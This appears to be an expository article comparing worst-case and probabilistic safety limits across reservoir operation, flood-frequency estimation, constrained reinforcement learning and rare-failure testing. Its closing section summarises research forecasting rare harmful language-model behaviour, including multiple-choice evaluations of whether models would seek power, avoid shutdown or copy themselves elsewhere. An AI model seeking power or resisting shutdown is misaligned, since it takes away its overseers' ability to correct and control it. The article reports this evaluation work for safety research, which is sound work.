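For larger problems, the only evidence is experimental. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost at any step of an episode and trains a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, while disturbing its dynamics. In a test with different disturbances, the robot stayed below the limit and earned more reward than robots trained by the other methods, although it had earned less during training. The test disturbances were smaller than those in training (1.5 compared with 2.0), so the result shows that robust training can help within the range it covers, but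 not whether it helps outside that range.

### Protection and its price

A worst-case limit is most useful when nobody can estimate the probability of a failure, which is often the case when other people cause it. An attacker who discovers a fault that affects one in a million ordinary requests can trigger it every time. The original probability is then little use for estimating the harm, but a limit that holds for every request also covers the attacker's.

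Worst-case limits can also be added together without assuming that failures are independent. If each of 1,000 delivery robots can never cause more than $5 of damage a day, the fleet can never cause more than $5,000 a day, even if one fault affects every robot at once. Accountability is another advantage. Cuvelier and colleagues point out that an operator with a provably optimal rule can show after a shortage that they took every possible action to prevent it.

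The usual objection to worst-case limits is that they are too conservative. At Eupen, water that the operator holds back for an almost impossible drought cannot generate electricity. A worst-case limit may also harm something it doesn't cover. In *An explicit robust optimization framework for multipurpose cascade reservoir operation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of making policies robust for two large reservoirs on China's Hanjiang River. With most of these methods, the policies with the least uncertainty about hydropower and water deliveries altered the river's natural flow considerably more. Optimising for the single worst simulated result can also make a policy unstable, because one extreme event then determines the policy.

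How conservative a worst-case limit is depends mainly on the set of events it covers. The budgeted reserve of 31 units and the interval reserve of 104 are both worst-case requirements, but for different sets. A smaller set requires a smaller reserve but protects against fewer events, so the designer has to decide which events to leave out.

Two worst-case limits can conflict. Suppose a reservoir holds 100 units, the worst drought requires 70 units in storage on 1 May, and the worst flood requires 40 units of free space on the same day. No policy can meet both requirements. Unless the owners build a larger dam or find another source of water, they have to drop the most extreme droughts or floods from the sets that the policy must handle. To choose sensibly which to drop, they need some idea of how likely each one is.

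## Four formulations compared on the Red River reservoirs

Small invented problems show what each kind of limit can allow, but not how much the choice matters at a real dam. In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) tested this on the Red River reservoirs in Vietnam. They optimised the reservoirs' operation under four formulations, each a different way of turning the same goals into numbers, and then scored each formulation's policies on the objectives of the other three.

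### Four reservoirs above Hanoi

The system's four largest reservoirs can hold 22.67 billion cubic metres. Son La and Hoa Binh account for nearly 80% of that capacity. Both are on the Da River, which supplies about half the total flow. Hoa Binh is the last dam on the Da before Hanoi, so it matters most for protecting the city from floods. Hanoi's dikes are 13.4 metres high.

Each day, a policy takes six inputs (the four storage levels, the total inflow and the date) and gives four releases. Each release is a weighted sum of 11 bell-shaped functions of the inputs, and 176 numbers define the policy. An evolutionary algorithm searches for good values of these numbers. It simulates policies on artificial river flows, scores them, keeps the best and makes new ones by combining and altering those. Quinn and colleagues generated the flows from 51 years of records and assumed that the climate would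 not change.

This direct search needs only a policy's final scores. Dynamic programming needs objectives that add up from one day to the next, so it cannot handle a formulation that averages power but takes a percentile of floods. The drawback of direct search is computing time, which came to 1.7 million hours for three of the four formulations.

Each search produces a set of policies, none of which can be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. A "worst-case policy" below therefore means any member of a set that ranges from policies favouring hydropower to those favouring flood protection.

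### What each formulation measured

| Formulation | Simulated flows | Hydropower and water supply | Flooding at Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 50 sequences of 20 years | 20-year average, in the worst of 50 sequences | 20-year average damage, in the worst of 50 sequences |
| Worst first percentile | 1,000 single years | Yearly average, in the 1-in-100 bad year | Highest level of the year, in the 1-in-100 bad year |
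| Expected value | 1,000 single years | Average over all years | Same as worst first percentile |
| Expected value and variability | 1,000 single years | Same as expected value, plus the standard deviation of yearly hydropower | Same as worst first percentile |

The three formulations with single years also try to shorten the time for which the river stays above 6 metres, the first alarm level.

The worst-case formulation uses a damage function $F$ of the water level $z$ at Hanoi. Damage is zero up to 6 metres, rises slowly up to the second alarm level of 11.25 metres, and then climbs steeply as a fourth-degree polynomial. Twenty years have 7,300 days, so the flood objective is

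$$\max_{i \le 50}\ \frac{1}{7300}\sum_{t=1}^{7300} F(z_{t,i})$$

where $i$ is the sequence and $t$ the day. The other three formulations use no damage function. Their flood objective is the 99th percentile, over the 1,000 simulated years, of the highest level above 11.25 metres:

$$Q_{0.99}\Big[\max_{t \le 365}\ \max(z_{t,i} - 11.25,\ 0)\Big]$$

They also require this quantity to be at most 2.15 metres. Since 11.25 plus 2.15 is 13.4, the water may rise above the dikes in at most about 1% of the simulated years. This limits a probability over a whole episode, here a year, rather than a tail average. If years are independent, a policy exactly at the limit has an 18% chance of the river rising above the dikes at least once in 20 years.

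The names of the formulations can therefore be misleading. The "worst-case" formulation averages flood damage over 20 years before taking a maximum, while the "expected-value" formulation does not average floods. Quinn and colleagues kept the percentile for floods in the expected-value formulation because floods do not threaten Hanoi in an average year. They set no flood limit in the worst-case formulation because its damage score has no units and they did not know what value would be acceptable.

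### How an average hides a disaster

Suppose policy A causes damage of 6 every year, whatever the flows. Policy B causes no damage in most years, but in 20 of the 50 sequences it causes damage of 100 in one year.

| Measure of damage | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 1,000 years | 6 | 2 |
| Worst of the 50 averages | 6 | 5 |
| 99th percentile of single years | 6 | 100 |
| Worst single year | 6 | 100 |

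A planner who minimises the worst of the 50 averages chooses policy B. The maximum is taken after each sequence is averaged, so one disaster counts as 100/20 = 5 instead of 100. B floods the city badly in 2% of years, although the planner may believe it guards against the worst case.

The 99th percentile can miss a disaster that occurs in fewer than 1% of years. If B's disaster occurred in only five of the 1,000 years, B's 99th percentile would be zero, and B would rank ahead of A on this measure too. A would still rank ahead only on the worst single year.

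### Scores on new flows

A policy can score well because it suits the particular flows used in the search. To check for this, Quinn and colleagues simulated every policy again on samples 100 times as large, with 5,000 sequences of 20 years for the worst-case objectives and 100,000 single years for the others. If policies from every formulation get worse on a measure, the measure itself is unstable. If policies from only some formulations get worse, those policies have probably overfitted the original flows.

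Nearly all the policies got worse on the worst-case objectives. This is expected because, if the sequences are independent, there is a 99% chance that the largest damage in the combined sample comes from one of the 5,000 new sequences. The decline would matter little if the policies kept the same order, as they largely did for hydropower, where output cannot fall below a certain minimum. On the flood objective, however, the order changed, and some policies that ranked relatively poorly in the original sample ranked relatively well in the new one. Flood damage has no upper bound here, and the polynomial is steep, so a few extreme days can dominate the score.

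The percentile objectives were much more stable. Policies from the percentile formulation protected Hanoi against the 100-year flood on both the old and the new flows, but they produced less hydropower on average. The tradeoff was uneven, because the expected-value policies still did fairly well on hydropower in a bad year.

The worst-case policies kept the reservoirs fuller than comparable policies from the other formulations. They did well on every formulation's hydropower objective, but several failed to protect Hanoi against the 100-year flood. Quinn and colleagues traced what happens under a compromise policy from the worst-case set. Early in the monsoon the reservoirs release little, so the river at Hanoi stays low. Once the largest reservoirs are full they have to spill, and the river rises quickly while a smaller reservoir still has unused space. Under the compromise policy from the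 percentile set, the reservoirs release water as they fill, so the river is often near 6 metres but exceeds 11.25 metres less often.

The expected-value policies did worse on the 100-year flood with new flows than with the original ones. Quinn and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, because the worst-case and percentile policies showed no such systematic decline. The expected-value and percentile formulations had the same flood objective and the same 2.15-metre limit, but scoring the other goals differently was enough to make the expected-value policies' flood protection less dependable.

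Adding the standard deviation of hydropower reduced the overfitting but did not remove it. It also reduced average power. The policies with the steadiest output produced about as much power on average as the percentile policies did in a 1-in-100 bad year. An operator can lower the standard deviation by wasting water in wet years. The percentile policies also had fairly steady output, but lost less average power.

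### How much the order of averaging explains

The worst-case and percentile formulations differ in more than the order of averaging. The worst-case formulation takes the maximum of a steep damage function, while the percentile formulation takes a percentile of the water level itself and also has a flood limit. The lack of a flood limit alone could explain why some worst-case policies fail the 100-year standard, since nothing removed the policies that favoured hydropower most. It is fairer to compare the best flood policy from each set. The one from the worst-case set still let water over the dikes more often, though this was rare under both.

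The percentile policies also had low damage on the worst-case formulation's own flood objective. Good flood policies could therefore score well on that objective, but the search that used it did not reliably find them. Noise probably caused part of the failure, alongside the averaging.

Quinn and colleagues conclude that minimising expected flood damage may be ill-advised. Their evidence is indirect, because no formulation minimised plain expected damage. The closest took the worst of 50 averages. The study is strong evidence that this combination of averaging, steep penalties and a maximum can fail, but weaker evidence against minimising expected damage alone.

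### Comparisons elsewhere

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) examines how often different measures rank the same options in the same order. It splits each measure into three steps: converting the results if necessary (for example, into regret, the gap between an option and the best one available in that scenario), choosing which scenarios to count, and combining the results into one number. It applies ten measures to the water supply of Adelaide, Australia, to Lake Como, and to the Waas, an imaginary river modelled on a Dutch branch of the Rhine. The table gives the share of pairs of options that two measures put in the same order.

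| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Waas, flood damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and worst case | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Best case and worst case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Average and undesirable deviations | 67% | 92% | 11% | 87% | 78% |

"Undesirable deviations" adds up how far an option's results in its worse half of scenarios fall short of its own median.

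In four of the five columns, it made little difference whether the planner used the average or the worst case. An option that does better in every scenario has a better average and a better worst case, and many pairs of options may have come close to this. Adelaide differs because many plans had zero reliability in the worst scenario, so they tied on the worst case.

McPhail and colleagues varied only how to treat results across scenarios, so their finding does not necessarily contradict the Red River study. Their flood measure for Lake Como is the share of days on which the lake stays below the flood threshold. This measure already averages over time and ignores depth, so neither the average nor the worst case across scenarios can distinguish a flood of a centimetre from one of a metre. Two rankings can also agree closely and still put different policies first. Lake Como had 19 policies,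 which form 171 pairs, so 95% agreement means that the rankings order about nine pairs differently.

In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), Herman, Reed and colleagues found larger practical differences when planning water supply for the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. Their choices of method changed the plans substantially, but the measure of robustness was only part of the cause, because the choices also included how to generate the plans and sample the scenarios. They recommend asking the people affected for several minimum requirements and preferring plans that satisfy them in as many scenarios as possible. This resembles a probability limit, but a share of scenarios is a probability only if someone has estimated how likely each scenario is.

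*How robust is a robust policy?* (Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt, 2016) noted that planners had little guidance on choosing a robustness measure. Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues (2025) disagree most directly with the Red River study. In *Solving the robustness puzzle*, they recommend the worst case for risk-averse users. They tested six measures on a proposed dam in northern Australia and on Lake Como, under one set of similar future climates and one set of diverse ones. They either optimised each measure directly, or optimised ordinary performance in each scenario and then used the measure to choose among the resulting policies.

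The two studies can both be right about the worst case. Huang and colleagues used 15 scenarios for the dam and nine for Lake Como, and evaluated the policies on the same scenarios used to find them, so their test cannot show whether a maximum gets worse on new samples. Their flood measure, the average number of days a year above a threshold, also cannot exceed 365, whereas at the Red River the worst case was least reliable for damage, which has no upper bound.

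The studies agree on variability. When Huang and colleagues optimised undesirable deviations directly for the Australian dam, they found policies that met demand on almost no days. A policy that always fails has no bad deviations from its median, so it gets an almost perfect score. The measure caused much less trouble when they used it only to choose among policies that already worked well in at least one scenario. Bartholomew and Kwakkel, by contrast, compared three methods on a standard lake-pollution problem and found that methods that considered robustness more during the search produced more robust solutions. Optimising robustness directly can therefore help, provided that the measure does not give good scores to policies that consistently fail.

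None of these comparisons separates the form of the objective from the form of the safety limit. Wu, Zhou and Leonard (2022), in *Evolutionary algorithm-based multiobjective reservoir operation policy optimisation under uncertainty*, did this for Danjiangkou, a large reservoir on China's Han River. Their objectives were the total energy in a year and the power in the weakest month. They calculated these either as the average or as the worst case over 100 simulated years, and combined each version with three treatments of the minimum storage and release:

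- less than a 1% chance of falling below the minimum
- no violation in any simulated year
- no fixed limit, with the chance of a violation as a third objective

In tests on 50 new years, the choice between average and worst-case objectives made little difference to how the reservoir behaved. The form of the limit mattered much more. Every policy with the 1% limit produced more energy, and more power in the weakest month, than any policy that allowed no violation. The third treatment gave a range of policies that covered both groups.

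Wu and colleagues applied the 1% limit to all months of all simulated years together. Over 1,200 months, storage can fall below the minimum in up to 11 months. If those months are all in different years, 11% of years contain a failure.

### The order of averaging for a learning agent

The costs from an agent's training run form a similar grid, with steps in place of days and episodes in place of simulated sequences. If all episodes have the same length, averaging over steps and episodes gives the same answer in either order, but a designer who combines an average with a maximum or a percentile has to decide which to apply first.

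Most constrained learning methods, including those that use a tail average, begin by adding up the cost within each episode. An episode with one catastrophic step may have a lower total than an episode full of minor faults, and training then concentrates on the minor faults. This focus is correct if the costs are accurate and the harms add up. If the catastrophic step has too low a cost, or no number of minor faults could be as bad, no later treatment of the totals can correct the mistake. The robust methods of Ma and colleagues, like the worst-case formulation at the Red River, take a maximum over averages, whereas *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* first takes the highest cost at any step.

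Averaging cost per step creates another problem if the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. A collision with a cost of 90 averages 0.9 per step in an episode of 100 steps and 0.1 in an episode of 900, so the agent can improve its score by adding 800 harmless steps after the collision. How the designer divides time into episodes matters for the same reason. If a delivery robot's whole month counts as one episode, the average can hide a terrible delivery among hundreds of good ones, as it hid a terrible year in the 20-year sequences.

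An ordinary algorithm that adds up costs can still limit the worst step. The designer adds the highest cost so far, $M_t$, to the state and charges the agent only when it sets a new record:

$$\max_t c_t = \sum_t \max(c_t - M_{t-1},\ 0), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

If the costs at four steps are 2, 5, 3 and 9, the charges are 2, 3, 0 and 4, which add up to 9, the highest of the four costs. A limit on the expected total therefore caps the average of each episode's highest cost.

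The check on new flows also applies to constrained reinforcement learning. A designer can run each trained agent on many new episodes and score it on measures not used in its training. If the agents get worse on a measure regardless of training objective, that measure is a poor guide to which agent is safer. If only the agents trained with one objective get worse, they have probably overfitted.

New episodes from the same simulator cannot reveal errors in the simulator. Dobson (2018), in *Uncertainty in modelling and optimising operations of reservoir systems*, studied two British reservoirs operated by two water companies and varied the model instead of the objective. Assumptions about whether the companies coordinated their decisions changed the estimated pumping cost by up to £200 a day, about a quarter of the total. Optimising under several versions of the model at once produced a more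 robust set of policies than conventional optimisation.

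## Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Testing an agent on new episodes can show whether it meets a probability limit, but a strict limit requires a very long test. If an agent fails with probability $p$ in each episode, independently, it completes $n$ episodes without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

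$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with this confidence that an agent's failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 per episode, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure. A 65-year flow record without a failure shows only that the yearly probability is below about 4.5%, at the same confidence.

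### Counting trials

An agent can still pass after a failure if the test is longer.

| Failures during the test | 95% upper bound | Episodes needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 170,000 |

The tester has to choose a row in advance. Suppose they plan 30,000 episodes but would extend the test to 47,000 if they see one failure. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit could then pass with either no failures in 30,000 episodes or one in 47,000, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to almost 8%.

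Good agents often fail the test as well. An agent that fails once in 20,000 episodes fails half as often as the limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 285,000 episodes. Retraining produces a new policy, so the count restarts from zero.

The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. Thirty thousand drone flights in still air say very little about flights in wind.

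### Why a general bound needs more episodes

The training method of Mestres and colleagues, which limits the failure probability of every policy during training, needs far more episodes than a clean run. To estimate the constraint at one update, Mestres and colleagues require at least

$$N = \frac{2B^2 \log(4/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $B$ is the largest size that one episode's estimate can have, $\epsilon$ is the margin of error and $\bar\delta$ is the probability of exceeding it. With $B = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\bar\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is 4.38 and $N$ is about 8.8 million. A clean run of 3,000 episodes is enough to show that a failure rate is below 0.001.

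Part of the difference arises because the formula is general. It allows estimates anywhere between −1 and 1, while a record of failures contains only zeros and ones. It also covers errors in both directions and reserves half of the error probability for the gradient. Without these allowances, the requirement would be about 1.5 million.

That is still 500 times as many episodes as the clean run, because the general bound guarantees an estimate within 0.001 of the true failure rate, even if that rate is 50%, where results vary most from episode to episode. The clean run needs fewer episodes because it only rules out high failure rates, and only if no episode fails. A learning program can't depend on that, since it has to measure policies that do fail.

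### Estimating floods from short records

A river supplies only one flood season a year, so hydrologists cannot simply run more trials. They fit a curve to the floods they have and extend it to rarer ones. The current federal guidelines in the United States, known as Bulletin 17C, are by England, Cohn and colleagues (2018), in *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency*. In the simplest case, the method has four steps:

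1. Take the highest flow of each year.
2. Calculate the mean, standard deviation and skew of the logarithms of these flows. Skew measures how lopsided the distribution is.
3. Fit a log-Pearson Type III distribution, a flexible curve that these three numbers determine.
4. Read off the flow that the river exceeds with a given probability each year. The flow with a 1% probability is the 100-year flood.

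England and colleagues apply this to the Moose River at Victory, Vermont, using 68 annual peaks from 1947 to 2014. Flows are in cubic feet per second.

| Probability of a larger flood in a year | Estimated flow | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3,911 | 3,426–5,038 |
| 1% | 4,957 | 4,131–7,735 |
| 0.5% | 5,519 | 4,476–9,616 |
| 0.2% | 6,313 | 4,929–12,850 |

The 100-year flood is estimated at about 140 cubic metres per second (4,957 cubic feet per second), with a confidence interval from 117 to 219 cubic metres per second. An engineer who builds a flood wall for that estimate also needs to know how uncertain the wall's failure probability is. The lower confidence limit for a 0.2% flood, which has a 0.2% chance of being exceeded each year, is 4,929 cubic feet per second, and the upper limit for a 4% flood is 5,038. Both are close to the wall's design flow of 4,957, so the true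 probability of a flood above the wall could be anywhere from about 0.2% to slightly over 4% a year, a twentyfold range.

No flood in the 68 years exceeded 4,957, so an engineer who only counted exceedances would get a comparable upper bound of 5.3%. The fitted curve is hardly better at that flow, but much better for larger floods. For a flow of 9,616, nearly twice the highest on record, counting still gives 5.3%, while the curve gives 0.5%. The extra precision comes from assuming the curve has the right shape. England and colleagues acknowledge that real floods do not fit any one known distribution and that hydrologists choose a reasonable one to make the problem tractable.

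Hydrologists can also choose the shape using extreme-value theory, which proves that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. They can fit such a distribution to the yearly maxima, or a related one to all flows above a threshold. A threshold provides more data when a year has several large floods, but the analyst must avoid counting one long flood twice.

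### Information from other rivers and earlier centuries

The skew has a strong effect on the extreme end of the curve, and one large flood can change it considerably in a short record. The guidelines therefore combine the skew at the site, $\hat\gamma$, with a regional value $G$ estimated from other rivers. Each one's weight depends on the other's mean squared error (MSE):

$$\tilde G = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_G\,\hat\gamma + \mathrm{MSE}_{\hat\gamma}\,G}{\mathrm{MSE}_G + \mathrm{MSE}_{\hat\gamma}}$$

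For the Moose River, the site's skew is 0.397 with an error of 0.10, and the regional skew is 0.44 with an error of 0.078. The combined value is 0.421. Using only the site's skew widens the confidence intervals for rare floods. Data from a nearby river with a longer record can also supplement a very short record at a site, provided that the two records overlap by at least 10 years and are closely enough correlated.

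Evidence of palaeofloods, which occurred before written records, can extend a river's flood record by centuries. Large floods leave sediment and other traces high above the river's normal level, and radiocarbon dating gives their approximate age. On the American River in California, geologists found evidence of a flood around the year 650 with a flow of 600,000 to 850,000 cubic feet per second. Three later floods, in about 1437, 1574 and 1711, had flows of 400,000 to 550,000. The largest flow measured since 1905 is 298,000.

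An absence of flood traces is also evidence that large floods are rare. If any flood above 599,000 in the past 2,000 years would have left traces, and geologists found traces of only one, the yearly probability of such a flood is probably well below 1%. The table of trial counts gives a 95% upper bound of 4.7/2,000, or about 0.24%.

The guidelines' fitting method uses such evidence by giving every year a range of possible flows. A year without measurements might have a flow anywhere below 599,000 cubic feet per second. The program fits an initial curve to the known floods, calculates the expected contribution of each unknown year under that curve, then fits the curve again, repeating these steps until the curve barely changes. For the American River, the estimate of the 100-year flood is 317,500 cubic feet per second, with an interval from 268,800 to 364,500. Relative to the estimate, this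 interval is much narrower than the Moose River's, though the rivers also differ in other ways.

More data can make an estimate worse if the data describe a different process. At Orestimba Creek in California, 12 of 82 annual peaks were zero. A statistical test identified the 30 smallest peaks as likely to distort the curve, so the fit uses only the fact that they were below a threshold. The size of a small peak in a dry year doesn't help estimate the size of a great flood. Floods caused by snowmelt and by hurricanes may also need separate curves. If the two kinds of flood are independent and exceed a given level with yearly probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that at least one does so in a given year is $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

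The largest floods are also the hardest to measure. Hydrologists often estimate the flows afterwards from high-water marks, with errors that can exceed 25%, and sometimes 100% in steep streams.

### From rare floods to reservoir failures

Bulletin 17C does not cover rivers where a reservoir substantially alters floods. At a dam, its flood-frequency curve describes only the natural inflow. The chance of failure also depends on the operating policy, which affects how full the lake is when a storm arrives and can therefore determine whether the storm is harmless or disastrous.

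Engineers therefore generate synthetic inflows and simulate the policy on them. A simple generator draws each month's flow at random while preserving that month's average, its variability and its correlation with the month before. The Red River study used this approach to test policies on 100,000 simulated years.

A long simulation reduces random sampling error but not error in the fitted curve. If an engineer generated 100,000 annual peaks from the fitted Moose River curve, about 1,000 of them, give or take 30, would exceed 4,957. The simulation would reproduce the curve's 1% probability almost exactly, but the true probability could still be 0.2% or 4%, because the curve was fitted to only 68 real floods. A better method draws a different plausible curve for each simulation, so the results reflect uncertainty about the curve as well as chance variation in the floods.

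### When the climate changes the probability

All these estimates assume stationarity, meaning that the statistical properties of floods don't change over time. USGS's *Hydroclimatic and Land-Use Factors Affecting Peak Streamflow* reports trends that contradict this in the north-central United States. Between 1921 and 2020, the median trend in yearly peak flow was a 41% increase at the sites studied in Illinois and a 48% increase at those in Iowa.

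A modest change in flood size can greatly alter the probability of a rare flood. If every flood on the Moose River became 20% larger, the present 100-year flow would have about a 3% chance of being exceeded each year instead of 1%. If the yearly probability rose steadily from 1% to 3% over 50 years, the chance of at least one flood exceeding that flow would be 64%, compared with 40% if the yearly probability stayed at 1%.

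One way to adjust for a trend is to fit a line to the logarithms of the yearly peaks, then calculate the flood curve from the line's value today and the scatter around it. USGS's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* (2025) tried this at 153 sites with significant trends or abrupt changes, and the method's assumptions held at 137. The 1% flood for 2020 conditions was mostly higher than the conventional estimate in Minnesota, Iowa and Illinois and lower in Montana and Wisconsin. A version that used rainfall, snowfall or temperature instead of the year gave similar results where both versions worked.

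A change in climate may not change the peak flows of rare and common floods by the same percentage. *Regional analysis of the dependence of peak-flow quantiles on climate* (2025) presents a method that estimates the effect separately for different flood probabilities.

Hydrologists have not agreed on whether to make an adjustment or which one is best. A run of wet decades can look like a lasting trend, and each additional parameter makes the estimate more uncertain. But ignoring a real increase leaves people with less protection than they expect. England and colleagues allow adjustments where the evidence is good enough but do not evaluate methods for making them.

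The US Army Corps of Engineers (2026), in *Incorporating Resilience to Nonstationary Hydrometeorological Conditions*, requires most projects that assume stationarity, including major updates to the manuals that govern dams, to assess changing conditions. The basic assessment can influence decisions, but changing the numbers in hydrological or economic calculations requires a more detailed analysis, which the Corps undertakes case by case. A project's assessment may therefore show that floods are becoming more frequent while its failure probability is still calculated as if their frequency were constant.

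According to the National Weather Service's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026), Atlas 15, a new national standard for rainfall estimates, will account for trends over time. The agency planned to release preliminary estimates for the contiguous states by September 2026. NOAA (2025) said the full release would use historical data to estimate present-day rainfall. A pilot for Montana also included climate model projections, which matter more for a dam that has to last another 50 years.

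### Simulating the rare failures of an agent

A designer with a simulator can choose which conditions to test. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. If condition $x_i$ has probability density $f$ in normal use and $g$ in the test, the estimated failure probability is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\text{failure}_i\}\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

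Suppose a drone meets one gust per flight, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and crashes if the gust exceeds 4. The chance of a crash is about 1 in 32,000. Estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 3.2 million flights in ordinary simulation. If the designer instead draws gusts with a mean of 4, about half the flights crash, and a crash at a gust of 4.5 has a weight of 0.000045. About 450 flights then give the same precision.

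The saving depends on knowing where failures occur. Suppose the drone also crashes in gusts below −4.2. Such gusts cause about 30% of all crashes, but a simulation centred on 4 would almost never produce one. The estimate would be about 30% too low, and the calculated standard error would not reflect the missing crashes.

Long episodes can also make the estimate unreliable, because the weight is a product over all the steps. If the designer raises each of 100 gusts by half a standard deviation, the weights vary so much that a handful of flights can determine the estimate.

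Splitting avoids weights by dividing a rare failure into more common stages. Suppose a drone drops below 5 metres in a tenth of flights, and a tenth of those continue below 2 metres. A tenth of those drop below 1 metre, and a tenth of those crash. The chance of a crash is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The designer saves the simulator's state whenever the drone reaches a stage and starts new flights from the saved states. With 1,000 flights per stage, the standard error would be about 19% of the estimate if the flights were independent. In contrast, 4,000 ordinary flights would probably include no crash. Splitting requires a measure of how close the agent is to failure, so it can miss a sudden fault that occurs at a safe height.

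### Allowing for errors in the simulator

Both methods estimate the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate in the real world. If a simulator gives a crash rate of 1 in 100,000 and the real drone has completed 300 flights safely, those flights alone support only an upper bound of 1%, and any lower estimate depends on the simulator being accurate.

Mestres and colleagues varied the drone's thrust, drag and control delays in simulation to prepare the policy for such differences. A failure rate averaged over the variations can still be low when one combination is very dangerous. A distributionally robust probability limit applies to the worst model in an uncertainty set $U$:

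$$\max_{P \in U}\ P(\text{failure}) \le \delta$$

Suppose a policy fails in simulation with probability $p$. If $U$ contains every model within a total variation distance $\eta$ of the simulator, the worst-case failure rate over $U$ is $p+\eta$. Even a policy with zero failure probability in simulation would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 only if $\eta$ were at most 1 in 10,000. Showing that the simulator is this accurate would be at least as hard as testing the real agent directly.

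A more permissive set allows each outcome to be at most, say, ten times as likely as in the simulator. The worst failure rate is then $10p$, so a policy that fails once in 100,000 simulated episodes meets the limit. Like a set based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this set excludes any failure that cannot occur in the simulator. The designer also needs evidence for the factor of ten, but a few real trials provide little evidence about rare events.

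### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model can have a harmful behaviour that is too rare to appear in a test but still appears in use, because tests typically include hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method similar to flood-frequency analysis.

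A language model's output is partly random, so a query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one next time. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability $p$ of the harmful behaviour for each query. For one specific output, they can calculate $p$ directly from the model's probabilities for successive words. Even if no query fails during a test, the values of $p$ show how close each one came to failure.

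They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and assume that the highest scores have the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three extreme-value families. If one query in $n$ has a score above $Q(n)$, then for large $n$

$$-\log n = a\,Q(n) + b$$

The program fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. Under this model, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose $-\log p$ is 12 for the riskiest query in 100 and 9 for the riskiest in 1,000. The factor is then 0.75, so the forecast is 6.75 for 10,000 queries and about 5.1 for 100,000. This means $p$ rises from 0.0006% at 100 queries to about 0.6% at 100,000.

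The overall risk from a set of queries can be much higher than the risk from the riskiest one. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk could be high even when no single query was especially risky.

### How accurate the forecasts were

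Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024. They made forecasts using sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. One group of tests checked for harmful information about chemical and biological substances. Another used multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The alternative method fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

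| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: share of queries above a risk threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Harmful information: chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Multiple choice: probability for the riskiest case | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Multiple choice: share of cases in which the model picks the harmful option | 1.05 | 4.10 |

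The Gumbel method did better on every measure in the table. The log-normal method probably did worse because most queries provide little information about the riskiest ones. Small floods distort a flood curve for the same reason. The log-normal method underestimated the risk of the worst query in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

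The errors were still large for a safety limit. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For the riskiest query, 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been wrong by factors of thousands. The probabilities were often tiny, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. Such a forecast may be good enough to identify a model that needs more testing, but it cannot reliably show that a model meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

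In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues generated 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained useful harmful information. The method's estimates of the riskiest query's probability of producing such an answer were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten. The method correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50% in three-quarters of cases. This approach takes much more computation, since even 100 answers per query means generating a million outputs. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling could reduce the computation.

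### Where the forecasts can fail

The forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes. It may change as hostile users adapt their queries to the model and ordinary users find new applications for it, much as a changing climate alters the floods that reach a dam.

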